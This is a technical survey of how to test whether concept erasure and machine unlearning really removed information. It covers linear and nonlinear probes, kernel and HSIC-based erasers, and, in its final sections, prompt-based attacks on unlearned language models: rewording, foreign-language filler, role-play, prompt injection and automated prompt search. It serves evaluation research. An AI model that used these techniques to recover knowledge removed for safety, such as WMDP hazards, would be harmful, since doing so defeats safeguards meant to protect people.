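A is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Its pseudoinverse, A⁺, undoes the rescaling. Q is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of AΣ_XY. The formula centres and whitens a vector, finds the part that correlates with the target, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it from the original vector.

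For a target with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ of the vectors, the formula simplifies to

r(x) = x − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s],

where s is the vector of covariances between the entries and Y.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with two-entry vectors (x₁, x₂). Let x₁ and Y be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let x₂ = x₁ + Y. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a linear probe can use the difference to predict Y. The overall mean μ is (0, 0) and s = (0, 1). The covariance matrix Σ has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its inverse has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). So sᵀΣ⁻¹ = (−1, 1) and sᵀΣ⁻¹s = 1. LEACE therefore subtracts x₂ − x₁ from the second entry, and each vector becomes (x₁, x₁).

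| Original vector | Y | Second entry set to zero | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both erasers make the class means equal. Setting the second entry to zero moves the vectors by a mean squared distance of 2, and LEACE moves them by 1. LEACE moves them less because it keeps the part of x₂ that can be predicted from x₁, which carries no information about Y.

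In this example, no attacker can recover Y afterwards, because each remaining point holds one case from each class. LEACE does not guarantee this in general. In the earlier example where Y is the product x₁x₂, the class means are equal from the start, so LEACE leaves every vector unchanged and Y stays fully recoverable.

### New data

LEACE equalises the class means in the sample used to fit it. A linear probe trained and scored on that sample performs at chance by construction, so its failure is not evidence about other data. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore define guardedness separately for a population and for a finite dataset, and they leave open how tightly one bounds the other.

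He and colleagues estimate the gap. The difference between class means in the sample is the true difference plus random error, and the eraser removes only the direction it estimated. What remains is mostly the error, whose size depends on the sample and not on how strongly the vectors originally encoded the target. For normally distributed classes with a strong original signal, a linear score pointed exactly along the remainder would have an AUC of about

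Φ(√((d − 1) / (2n·p(1 − p)))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d the number of entries, n the number of fitting cases and p the share that has the attribute. With 768 entries and 10,000 cases, this comes to 0.65 if half of the cases have the attribute and 0.82 if only 5% do. A real attacker does worse, having to estimate that direction from its own data, so He and colleagues treat the formula as a rough upper reference.

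In the experiments on face photographs, the in-sample probe scored exactly 0.5 every time. On new people, linear attackers averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model that produced the vectors. The leak is small, but an in-sample test would not have detected it. A developer who plans to release a fixed set of vectors can avoid the problem by fitting the eraser on exactly those vectors.

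### Leaks among people with the same task label

Linear guardedness constrains averages over the whole population. Suppose a hospital shares X-ray vectors so that others can detect collapsed lungs, but wants to hide whether a patient has a chest tube, which would reveal past treatment. Doctors treat collapsed lungs with chest tubes, so the two often occur together. He et al. used 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, in which 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

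Suppose a linear score detects collapsed lungs from guarded vectors, and a collapsed lung raises it by d on average, with or without a tube. If the score depended on the diagnosis alone, its mean would be 0.77d higher in the tube group, because 88% of patients with a tube have a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. But guardedness requires the two groups to have equal means. Among patients with the same diagnosis, those with a tube must therefore score 0.77d lower on average, and anyone who knows the diagnosis can use this difference to infer the tube. More generally, He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are associated, vectors can be linearly guarded both overall and within each task class only if the task classes also have equal means, in which case a linear model can't detect the task either.

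To measure the leak, they computed vectors with RAD-DINO, an image model trained on chest X-rays, and erased tube status with LEACE. Each attacker was the better of a logistic regression and a small neural network. They also tried task-conditional LEACE, which equalises the mean vectors of patients with and without a tube within each diagnosis. All figures below are AUCs on held-out patients.

| What the model predicts | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
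|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| The same, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

After LEACE, the vectors still reveal something about tube status that the diagnosis does not, since an attacker using them reaches an AUC of 0.771 among patients with the same diagnosis. A tester could wrongly conclude that they add nothing by comparing only the AUCs across all patients, where an attacker with the vectors but not the diagnosis reaches 0.804 and an attacker with only the diagnosis reaches 0.886.

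Detecting most of that leak requires a nonlinear classifier, though. Logistic regression reaches only 0.606, and part of this comes from the sampling error described above. When He and colleagues fitted LEACE on the same vectors it would release, logistic regression scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. The linear leak that the theorem guarantees was small here.

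LEACE also made the vectors much less useful to a linear model, which now had more trouble detecting collapsed lungs in patients with a tube than in patients without one. The task-conditional variant avoided about three quarters of this loss, with almost the same leakage within each diagnosis. This variant deliberately leaves tube status predictable through the diagnosis, so it would fail an ordinary linear-probe test even though it suits this release better. Another defence, which subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube, increased the leakage within each diagnosis, raising the neural network's AUC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.877 to 0.944.

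The hospital evidence comes from one pair of attributes, and each test fold contained only 34 images with a tube but no collapsed lung. He and colleagues therefore repeated the test on 85 pairs of attributes in the CelebA face photographs, using four image models. After LEACE, attackers who knew the task label reached an average AUC of 0.860 to 0.900 within task classes. For vectors from CLIP, one of the four models, logistic regression alone reached 0.579, and 0.619 in the third of pairs with the strongest association. Over all pairs, the task-conditional variant lost less utility, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The attributes in most pairs were only weakly associated, and the variant helped mainly where the association was strong.

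Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT vectors of biographies, then measured how much more often a classifier correctly identified the profession of one gender than of the other, among people in the same profession. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they refitted the classifier on the erased vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, even though a linear probe could no longer predict gender.

A weak association between task and attribute doesn't rule out such leaks. If the two are independent coin flips and the released bit records only whether they match, the bit alone carries no information about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the task label can work it out exactly. A tester should therefore repeat the probe within each task class and report each result, along with what the task label alone reveals about the attribute.

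### Leaks through a downstream classifier

Ravfogel and colleagues show that when a linear classifier uses erased vectors for some other task, its predictions can reveal the erased concept if it chooses among more than two classes. Developers often assume otherwise when they pass erased vectors to a linear classifier.

If the clusters in the four-quadrant example described earlier are at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and the attribute is positive where the two coordinates are equal, then the positive and negative groups both have a mean of zero, so the data are linearly guarded. Consider a four-class classifier with weight vectors α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1). At the point (1, 1), the class scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, the softmax gives the matching class a probability of 99.5%, as it does at the other three points. A second log-linear model can then recover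 the attribute exactly by taking the predicted class as input and outputting "positive" for the classes at (1, 1) and (−1, −1).

The leak comes from choosing the highest score, which is a nonlinear step. The class scores are linear functions of the vectors, so they remain guarded. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any data that linear boundaries divide into regions with a single attribute value each. They prove that the predictions can then reveal almost the full bit.

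The researchers also tested this on biographies, after using an earlier linear eraser called RLACE to hide gender in BERT vectors. Classifiers with four to eight output classes recovered almost all the information about gender. However, they were trained to leak gender, not to predict professions. The result shows that a leaking classifier exists, but not how much gender information an ordinary multiclass profession classifier leaks.

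When the downstream classifier has only two output classes, its predictions are safe under certain assumptions. A model that predicts gender from a yes-or-no prediction can only follow it, reverse it or ignore it. If following it revealed gender, the downstream classifier would be linearly predicting gender from the vectors, which guardedness is meant to rule out. Ravfogel and colleagues prove this for vectors guarded against log-linear models that can output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ. They prove a similar result for accuracy when both attribute values are equally common overall.

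These assumptions are stronger than equal class means. In the earlier example with values +1, −9, −1 and +9, LEACE would leave the vectors unchanged, yet a two-class classifier that reports the sign reveals the class 90% of the time. A tester can check for both kinds of leak by training a probe on the downstream classifier's predictions as well as on the vectors.

### Where a linear test is enough

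A linear test suits a system that passes the representations only to a linear model and uses the model's raw score, as when a regression ranks cases by a weighted sum. Guardedness then guarantees that every group in the fitting data has the same average score, whatever weights the model learns. No finite set of failed probes could establish this. But equal overall averages may not be what the application needs, as the hospital example shows.

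The test also takes little compute. In He and colleagues' face experiments, fitting an eraser and training and scoring all the probes and attackers took about 50 seconds per run on one high-end graphics processor. On the BERT biographies, LEACE ran roughly a hundred times faster than RLACE and was the only one of three methods to bring gender prediction down to chance with a small change to the vectors. Profession accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

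LEACE does little damage because it removes few dimensions, at most one fewer than the number of classes. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, it removed 17 dimensions. An older method repeatedly trains a probe and deletes the directions the probe uses. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions, and a probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

A small edit can still harm the model's predictions if the model relies on the concept. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech at every layer of LLaMA-7B, an early open language model from Meta. They fitted the erasers one layer at a time, because each erasure changes the vectors that later layers receive. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing the same number of random dimensions left it at 0.69. Spectral attribute removal, an earlier linear method,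 raised the loss to 3.24.

A linear test is too weak if other people can obtain the vectors. On the erased face vectors, linear attackers averaged at most 0.554 on new people, but a small neural network averaged between 0.863 and 0.903.

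## Testing with nonlinear probes

Suppose a developer has applied LEACE to a set of vectors, and two equally common groups, A and B, now both have a mean of 0 on one axis. Values on this axis follow a normal distribution in each group, with a standard deviation of 1 in group A and 3 in group B. A logistic regression on the axis outputs 50% for everyone, so it is right half the time. An attacker who looks at the distance from zero does better, because values far from zero come mostly from group B. The two densities are equal where

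exp(−x²/2) = (1/3)·exp(−x²/18),

which gives x² = (9/4)·ln 3, or |x| ≈ 1.57. The rule "group B if |x| exceeds 1.57" is right for 88% of group A and 60% of group B, or 74% overall.

The attacker needs only one extra feature, x². The log-odds of group B are (4/9)x² − ln 3, so a logistic regression with x² as an input can reproduce the true probabilities exactly. V-information is 0 bits for the linear family and about 0.27 bits for the family with x², which is all the information the axis contains.

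The developer might respond by making the variances equal as well. The theorem for linear probes then applies to the pair (x, x²), so a logistic regression on both features gains nothing. But suppose that group A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, while group B is 0 in 75% of cases and otherwise +2 or −2 with equal probability. Both groups have mean 0 and variance 1, and their third moments match too. The score 4x² − x⁴ − 1.5 is +1.5 for everyone in group A and −1.5 for everyone in group B. A probe that uses fourth powers therefore separates the groups perfectly, while one limited to squares and cubes gains 0 bits. Because nonlinear probes differ this much in strength, a claim of removal against them means little unless the developer specifies which ones it covers.

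Matching moments one by one soon becomes impractical, because a vector with 768 entries has about 295,000 distinct second moments and 14.6 billion distinct fourth moments. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) instead compare whole distributions. They learn a projection that minimises the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between distributions that, in the form they use, is zero only if they are identical. In practice the distance never quite reaches zero, and the small remainder can include a difference in means. They warn that a linear signal may survive and offer a version that runs LEACE first. A tester should therefore repeat the linear probe after any nonlinear erasure.

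### Erasing against one kernel

A kernel measures how similar two vectors are. It equals the dot product of two longer lists of features, one computed from each vector. For vectors with two entries, the kernel (x·y + 1)² corresponds to six features: a constant, the two entries, their squares and their product. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), corresponds to infinitely many. A linear classifier on these features is therefore nonlinear in the original vector.

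In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) extended linear erasure with kernels. Their method deletes one direction in the kernel's feature space while a classifier tries to recover the attribute there. It then trains a neural network to alter the original vectors so that their features match the result. They tested it on GloVe, an early set of word vectors, with labels for whether each word leans male or female. After linear erasure, a kernel classifier still recovered gender. The paper reports its accuracy as over 99% in the introduction and up to 98% in the detailed results.

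Erasing against a kernel helped mainly against attackers who used that same kernel with the same settings. Chance is about 50% here, and each figure is an average over several settings of the erasing kernel:

| Kernel used for the erasure | Attacker with the same kernel and settings | Attacker with the same type of kernel, other settings | Neural network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% | 97% |
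| Gaussian | 69% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 94% | 97% |

Protection is uneven even in the first column, where the polynomial and Gaussian averages have standard deviations of about 15 points. Ravfogel and colleagues hoped to find one kernel whose erasure would stop every attacker. They tried seven, including two mixtures of kernels, and none did.

Even on a single axis, two kernels can each give an attacker scores that the other cannot. An attacker can form the scores wx + b with the kernel x·y, and wx² + b with the kernel (x·y)². If one group sits at −1 and the other at +1, the linear attacker separates them perfectly, while the quadratic attacker gets x² = 1 for every point. In the variance example, the quadratic attacker succeeds and the linear attacker gains nothing. Neither family of scores contains the other, so the ordering argument does not apply to this pair. Adding a constant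 inside the kernel, as in (x·y + 1)², restores the linear features and gives a family that contains both. Ravfogel and colleagues write that linear features are not a subset of degree-2 features unless the vectors have a fixed coordinate, but adding the constant has the same effect as a fixed coordinate.

### Erasing all smooth dependence

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that kernel erasure stops only attackers whose probes are linear in one chosen feature space. An attacker who applies a further nonlinear function to those features may still succeed. The paper's method, Obliviator, aims for full statistical independence between the vectors and the attribute, which would prevent any probe from working.

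The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, measures dependence between the vector and the attribute. It is based on pairs of functions, f of the vector and g of the attribute, whose values rise and fall together. In the variance example, f(x) = x has zero covariance with membership of group B, but f(x) = x² has a covariance of 2. HSIC adds up the squared strengths of all such patterns. With linear functions it detects only what a linear probe could use, but with a Gaussian kernel it is zero exactly when the vector and the attribute are independent. The functions have to be smooth, because in any finite sample some jagged function will fit the attribute by chance.

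The estimate from n cases is

HSIC ≈ (1/n²)·trace(KHLH),

where K holds the similarity of every pair of vectors, L holds the similarity of every pair of attribute values, and H subtracts the averages. The result is large when people who share an attribute value also tend to have similar vectors.

Obliviator works in rounds of two steps. First, it trains a small neural network to re-encode the vectors so that the output has low HSIC with the unwanted attribute and high HSIC with the original vectors. A supervised version also keeps the output's HSIC with a task label, such as profession, high. Second, it solves an eigenvalue problem to find functions of the output that carry as much of the wanted information as possible and have no measured covariance with the attribute. The values of these functions are the input to the next round. When Akbari and colleagues instead trained a single encoder,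 with one or four hidden layers, accuracy at predicting gender fell at first and then levelled off above chance.

They tested Obliviator on Bias in Bios, a collection of online biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 professions. Always guessing "male" is right 53.7% of the time. Obliviator brought the best probe's accuracy close to that figure in every set-up. With the best earlier method, accuracy stayed 8 points above it on ordinary BERT vectors, and 14 points above it when BERT had first been fine-tuned on the professions and the erasers could also use the profession labels.

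### What nonlinear erasure costs

The last few points of accuracy take the longest to remove. On BERT vectors, the unsupervised version of Obliviator took 22 seconds to reduce gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%, and 324 seconds to reduce it from 60% to chance. Erasure also made the vectors less useful for identifying professions. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) ran Obliviator on the same task and found that a classifier identified professions with about 80% accuracy on unerased BERT vectors. Once gender accuracy had fallen to about 56%, profession accuracy was about 56% with the unsupervised version and about 61% with the supervised version.

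How much erasure lowers task accuracy depends partly on the model that produced the vectors. Akbari and colleagues found that supervised erasure only mildly lowered accuracy at predicting profession from the vectors of DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger and more recent model than BERT. They conclude that the trade-off reflects what a particular model has learned and does not necessarily reflect a real-world link between profession and the erased attribute.

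The outcome of erasure also depends on how strongly the task and the attribute are correlated in the data. Akbari and colleagues tested this with tweets labelled happy or sad, where the attribute was race, inferred from dialect. They varied the share of African-American English among the happy tweets and gave the sad tweets the opposite share. The table shows sentiment accuracy at successive stages of the erasure.

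| Race accuracy of the probe | 50% share | 60% share | 70% share | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |

Erasing race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than a point with an even split, and by almost 15 points with an 80% share. Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a skewed sample giving a biased estimate of HSIC, but simple arithmetic explains much of it. At an 80% share, anyone who knows a tweet's sentiment can guess its dialect correctly 80% of the time. If a sentiment classifier has accuracy a and its mistakes are equally common in every group, an attacker can guess the dialect from its predictions with accuracy 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a). Keeping every attacker at or below 55% therefore limits a to 58.3%, and the measured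 figure is 57.8%. No eraser could do much better on such data without making more mistakes on some groups than on others.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Simai and colleagues published their own method in October 2026. An encoder turns each vector X into a code Z with 512 entries, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and the true value of the attribute C. The training objective adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on the HSIC between Z and C. Because the decoder receives C separately, the code doesn't need to contain it. If Z is independent of C, then

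I(X; Z) = H(X|C) − H(X|Z, C).

The first term on the right depends only on the data, so the code keeps the most information when the decoder can recover X exactly. On the BERT biographies, the method kept profession accuracy at about 74% with gender accuracy at about 56%, without using profession labels. Supervised Obliviator's profession accuracy was 13 points lower.

Simai and colleagues also prove a guarantee for discrete variables. They assume that an attribute C and independent content U together produce each vector X, and that different pairs of U and C always produce different vectors. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and the code Z is independent of C in the whole population, then Z keeps as much information about X as any code that reveals nothing about C could.

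The first half of that conclusion is the definition of independence. The theorem adds only the second half, about what the code preserves. As Simai and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem doesn't show that training on a finite sample reaches either condition, so a developer who uses the method still has to test the result.

The assumption that U and C are independent also fails for real biographies, since men and women are not equally common in every profession. Simai and colleagues simulated this failure with three hidden numbers, tying one of them more and more closely to the attribute. In this small example, breaking the assumption reduced utility but did not cause a leak. A probe for the attribute stayed at chance throughout. The tied number became gradually harder to recover from the code, while the other two remained almost fully recoverable.

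### Running the test

The procedure is the same as for linear probes, but uses a fresh set of varied probes instead of one. Akbari and colleagues use ten and report the highest accuracy among them. Three are neural networks with two hidden layers of 128 units, identical except for their random seeds. The other seven are support vector machines, which find the boundary with the widest margin between classes, here using a Gaussian kernel with seven different settings. A deeper network and several random forests recovered less than this set did, so a larger probe isn't necessarily stronger.

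Using several families of probe matters because the best one varies by dataset. Simai and colleagues attacked their erased BERT vectors with three kinds of probe. The second-to-last column uses tweets labelled for whether they mention another user, and the last column uses the sentiment tweets.

| Probe | Gender, biographies | Race, mention tweets | Race, sentiment tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the larger group | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
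| Neural network with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Vote among nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On the mention tweets, a tester who ran only the neural network would report a leak of 2.8 points, but the nearest-neighbour vote gives 7.2.

Taking the maximum score amounts to testing the union of all the families, but it can also inflate the result through luck. On 1,000 test cases with an evenly split attribute, the best of ten useless probes would score about 52.4% on average if their errors were independent. To correct for this, the tester can choose the best probe on validation data and score only that one on the test data, or repeat He and colleagues' label shuffling with all ten probes and use the highest of those scores as the baseline.

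The eraser's results also depend on its random seed. Akbari and colleagues report the worst of their runs, whereas Simai and colleagues train each method with five seeds and report the run with the best trade-off. The best run shows what a method can achieve, but a developer who releases vectors from a particular run has to test that run.

### Probes that fail to train

A probe may score at chance because it failed to learn. Akbari and colleagues saw this when they erased gender using a single encoder with four hidden layers. Their neural-network probes stayed at chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80%. When they reduced the number of dimensions with Obliviator's second step and trained the networks again, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine. The reduction can't have added information about gender, so the information must already have been in the vectors,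 in a form that the networks had trouble learning.

Simai and colleagues report a similar result for toxicity in the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model. One method they compared shifts the activations so that the mean and covariance of toxic text match those of harmless text. Newly trained probes detected toxicity with 86.8% accuracy before this change and 71.3% after it. Undoing the change with its known inverse raised accuracy to 84.9%. The change is an invertible linear map plus a constant, so the first layer of a neural network can represent its inverse exactly. A network with unrestricted weights can therefore use the same information whether or not the change is undone, and the 13.6-point gap comes from training. An attacker who knows which method the developer used can close this gap by inverting the change, without a better probe.

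Several checks can expose such failures. A large gap between families is the clearest warning, as it was with the single encoder. The tester can also reduce the dimensions, undo any invertible step of the erasure, and retrain. Akbari and colleagues also recommend checking accuracy on the training data. If a flexible probe can't fit even that data, the groups probably overlap. During Obliviator's erasure, the training accuracy of a network with five hidden layers fell almost to chance.

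Low training accuracy is ambiguous, though, because it can also result from failed optimisation. One control is to train the same network on the same erased vectors to predict something they should still contain, such as profession. If the network can't learn that either, its failure on gender is little evidence of removal. If it can, the failure is better evidence, though gender may still be present in a form that is harder to learn.

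A permutation test requires no training. The tester computes the HSIC between held-out vectors and the attribute, recomputes it after each of many shuffles of the attribute labels, and checks whether the real value is unusually high compared with the shuffled ones. Simai and colleagues ran this test on 20 separate subsamples of the tweets, with 500 shuffles and a significance level of 5%. At that level, about one of the 20 tests would detect dependence even if the vectors were independent of the attribute.

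| Vectors | 1,000 cases | 2,000 cases | 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT, either dataset | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, mention tweets | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, sentiment tweets | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The erased vectors look independent of race when tested on 1,000 cases, but with 5,000 the test detects dependence in at least half of the subsamples, so the method has not reached the independence its guarantee assumes. The test may also be lenient, because the eraser was trained to lower HSIC with the same type of kernel, and in the GloVe experiments, erasure worked best against the kernel it was built for. A tester who reports that a permutation test or a set of probes found nothing should therefore state how many labelled cases they had.

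## Testing through prompts and jailbreaks

Chat service users can type questions and read replies but can't access the model's internal vectors, so the model itself has to retrieve the target information and state it. A prompt therefore tests whether the model will use information it has, while a probe tests only whether that information is present in a representation. A wrong reply may mean that the knowledge is gone, but the model may also have refused, misread the question, or answered in a form that the scoring program can't parse.

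Two attackers with this same access can use very different methods. One asks in ordinary ways, by rephrasing the question, putting solved examples before it, translating it, or asking indirectly (for instance, which novelist was born in a certain city instead of where a certain novelist was born). The other searches for an input that works, changing it after each failed reply. Common benchmarks test little of either method. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) argues that TOFU and similar benchmarks may greatly overestimate unlearning because they rely on direct or multiple-choice questions.

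### Asking in ordinary ways

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested eight unlearning methods on models from the Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3 families. They asked the WMDP-Bio questions as written and with five solved examples. They also had another language model reword the questions as a conversation or a poem, remove the technical terms, replace those terms with variables, or translate the questions. Finally, they put unrelated filler text in English, Latin or Hindi before the questions.

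They scored each reply in two ways. The first counted a reply only if its text was one of the letters A to D. The second took whichever of those letters had the highest output score, or logit, regardless of the text. The table shows accuracy by the second measure for two unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B. The original model scored 66.5%.

| Prompt | RMU | Erasure of Language Memory (ELM) |
|---|---|---|
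| Question as written | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| Reworded as a poem | 31.1% | 32.6% |
| Technical terms removed | 29.7% | 28.2% |
| Translated into French | 29.7% | 29.6% |
| English filler first | 32.3% | 39.8% |
| Latin filler first | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Hindi filler first | 30.7% | 57.1% |

The two models score similarly low on the original questions. Adding Hindi filler recovers most of the knowledge the ELM model seemed to have lost but barely changes the RMU model's score. The language alone doesn't explain this, since translating the questions into Hindi left the ELM model at 29%. The effect appeared in all four ELM models that Jang and colleagues tested separately, with gains of 18 to 25 points.

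Linear probes on the ELM model's activations also became accurate once the filler was added, so a tester who probed only the plain questions would have missed the knowledge.

Besides RMU, two other methods, PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting, kept their low scores under every kind of prompt without much loss of general ability. Tamper Attack Resistance, Gradient Difference, Representation Noising, and RMU combined with latent adversarial training also kept their low scores, but they lowered the models' scores on a 100-question version of MMLU, so part of their resistance may come from general damage to the models. Unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61% on that exam with PullBack & proJect, 59% with Representation Rerouting and 50% with Tamper Attack Resistance.

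Handwritten jailbreaks work on RMU models, so resistance to rewording is little evidence that a model will withstand a determined attacker. But an automated search can also miss simple prompts that work. Che and colleagues' best input attack on an ELM version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 38%, while Hindi filler raised such a model to 54% in Jang and colleagues' tests. The two versions may not be identical, since they scored 24% and 33% before any attack. Still, a tester who runs an automated search should also try ordinary prompts.

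### Text, probabilities and repeated sampling

On the questions as written, the RMU model replied with one of the four letters only 37% of the time. Its accuracy is 14% if all other replies count as wrong, 39% if they are left out, and 30% if each counts as a guess with a 25% chance of being right. A removal claim that quotes one of these figures is hard to interpret unless it also states the scoring rule.

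When the model gave no letter, the letter with the highest output score was right 25% of the time, which is chance. This is evidence against reading the 39% as a sign that malformed replies conceal knowledge the model still has. Across methods and prompts, Jang and colleagues found that accuracy from text correlated closely with accuracy from output scores, and they conclude that the format of unlearned models' answers probably doesn't conceal knowledge. These results cover only the choice among four letters, and the two measures could differ more for answers in full sentences.

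One reason is that most evaluations use greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next token. Chat services usually sample instead, so a less probable answer sometimes appears. *Leak@k* (2025) describes how sampling the first token of a sensitive answer can make the tokens that follow much more probable. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), which presents a benchmark of multi-step reasoning questions, includes plain sampling among its recovery methods for the same reason.

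An attacker can also ask again. If question i leaks with probability p_i each time, and the samples are independent, the expected share of questions that leak at least once in k attempts is

L_k = average over i of [1 − (1 − p_i)^k].

The average leak rate per reply doesn't show how many questions will leak under repeated attempts, and *Leak@k* criticises earlier work for reporting only that average. Suppose the average is 1%. If every question leaks 1% of the time, 100 attempts at each will expose about 63% of the questions. If one question in a hundred always leaks and the others never do, 100 attempts will expose the same 1% as a single attempt.

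This test takes far less computation when the tester can see token probabilities. A tester who knows the right answer can multiply the probabilities of its tokens to get the chance of that exact wording, without sampling any replies. If that chance were one in a thousand, it would take about a thousand sampled replies for the answer to appear. The model could also give the same answer in other words, so the calculated figure is a lower bound on the chance of a leak.

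### Searching for inputs that work

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, automated the search. They compared four unlearning methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using TOFU's 1% split, which covers 40 questions about two of the invented authors. The methods were: negative preference optimization (NPO), which trains the model away from the forgotten answers; SimNPO, a simpler variant; AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers; and RMU.

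A second language model wrote attack prompts and revised the ones that failed. A third, fine-tuned on TOFU, scored each reply for leakage from 0 to 1. An attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 0.2. The prompts fell into four categories: role-play, prompt injection (false claims of authority or instructions disguised as the system's own), rephrasing, and knowledge routing, which asks the model to complete a partly written text.

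| | NPO | SimNPO | AltPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget quality before attack | 0.919 | 0.999 | 0.919 | 0.765 |
| Role-play | 75.0% | 80.0% | 77.5% | 87.5% |
| Prompt injection | 85.0% | 83.8% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Rephrasing | 66.3% | 68.1% | 67.5% | 79.4% |
| Knowledge routing | 72.5% | 77.5% | 75.0% | 95.0% |
| Average over all eight types of prompt | 72.8% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 84.3% |

The same attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time on the unprotected base model. By this measure, unlearning gave little protection, even though SimNPO's forget quality was almost perfect. RMU did worst here despite holding up well under rewording in the WMDP tests, although those tests used a different target and model.

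These rates probably overstate how much the attacks recovered. One of the researchers checked ten replies without seeing the judge's scores and disagreed with the judge on three. In two, the reply was plausible but made up. For example, when asked about one author's parents, the model named an architect and a journalist instead of the florist and game developer in the biography, and the judge scored this 0.739. In the third, a correct disclosure scored 0.190 and counted as a failure. An attack that keeps revising prompts until the score passes a threshold will also count wrong replies as successes when the judge scores them too high. A tester would need to run the same attacks, with the same judge, on a model that was never trained on the two authors to see how much of the 72.8% is real recovery.

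Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into seven languages and asked them without any adversarial framing. Only 2.95% of replies counted as leaks, but this figure may be too low because they measured leaks with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that a reply shares with the reference answer. A correct answer in Arabic shares almost no words with an English reference, so it would have counted as forgotten unless the testers first translated the replies back. The leak rates of 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese fit this explanation. Testers who ask in other languages should score the replies by meaning.

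Prompts that caused leaks under one unlearning method often didn't under another. Across 320 matched pairs of question and prompt type, the correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29. A saved list of prompts that broke one model is therefore a weak test of the next, and testers have to search again for each model.

### Success keeps rising with the budget

The clearest evidence on how long to search comes from image models. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) tested three versions of the image generator SD-Turbo, each modified by a different method to stop producing sexual content. They attacked each version with budgets of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries, five times per budget.

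| Unlearning method | Mean success, 100 queries | Mean success, 10,000 queries | Highest of five runs, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0% | 8% | 20% |
| UCE | 0% | 65% | 80% |
| TraSCE | 0% | 60% | 80% |

Success rose with each increase in the query budget and had not levelled off at 10,000 queries. A tester who stopped at 100 would have reported perfect removal for all three methods and missed the large difference between ESD and the other two. The spread between runs also widened as the budget grew, so a single long run isn't enough either. The curves don't show where success would level off, so the success rate at one budget puts no upper limit on the rate at a larger one.

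Mansi and colleagues propose a certificate that is meant to avoid this dependence. An image generator first turns a prompt into a vector, its embedding, and then produces an image from that vector. The certificate uses both stages:

1. Take several hundred prompts that name the concept, and move each embedding by random distances along one direction, which a linear probe has linked to the concept.
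2. Let a classifier check whether the moved embedding still expresses the concept. Call the share that fails this check p₁, and treat every failure as a possible leak.
3. Generate images from the embeddings that pass, and let a second classifier look for the concept. Call the share in which it finds the concept p₂.
4. Add the two classifiers' measured error rates, e₁ and e₂, and a margin for each of the four estimates, because each comes from a finite sample.

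With the chosen confidence, the true leak rate is then at most

p₁ + p₂ + e₁ + e₂ + the four margins.

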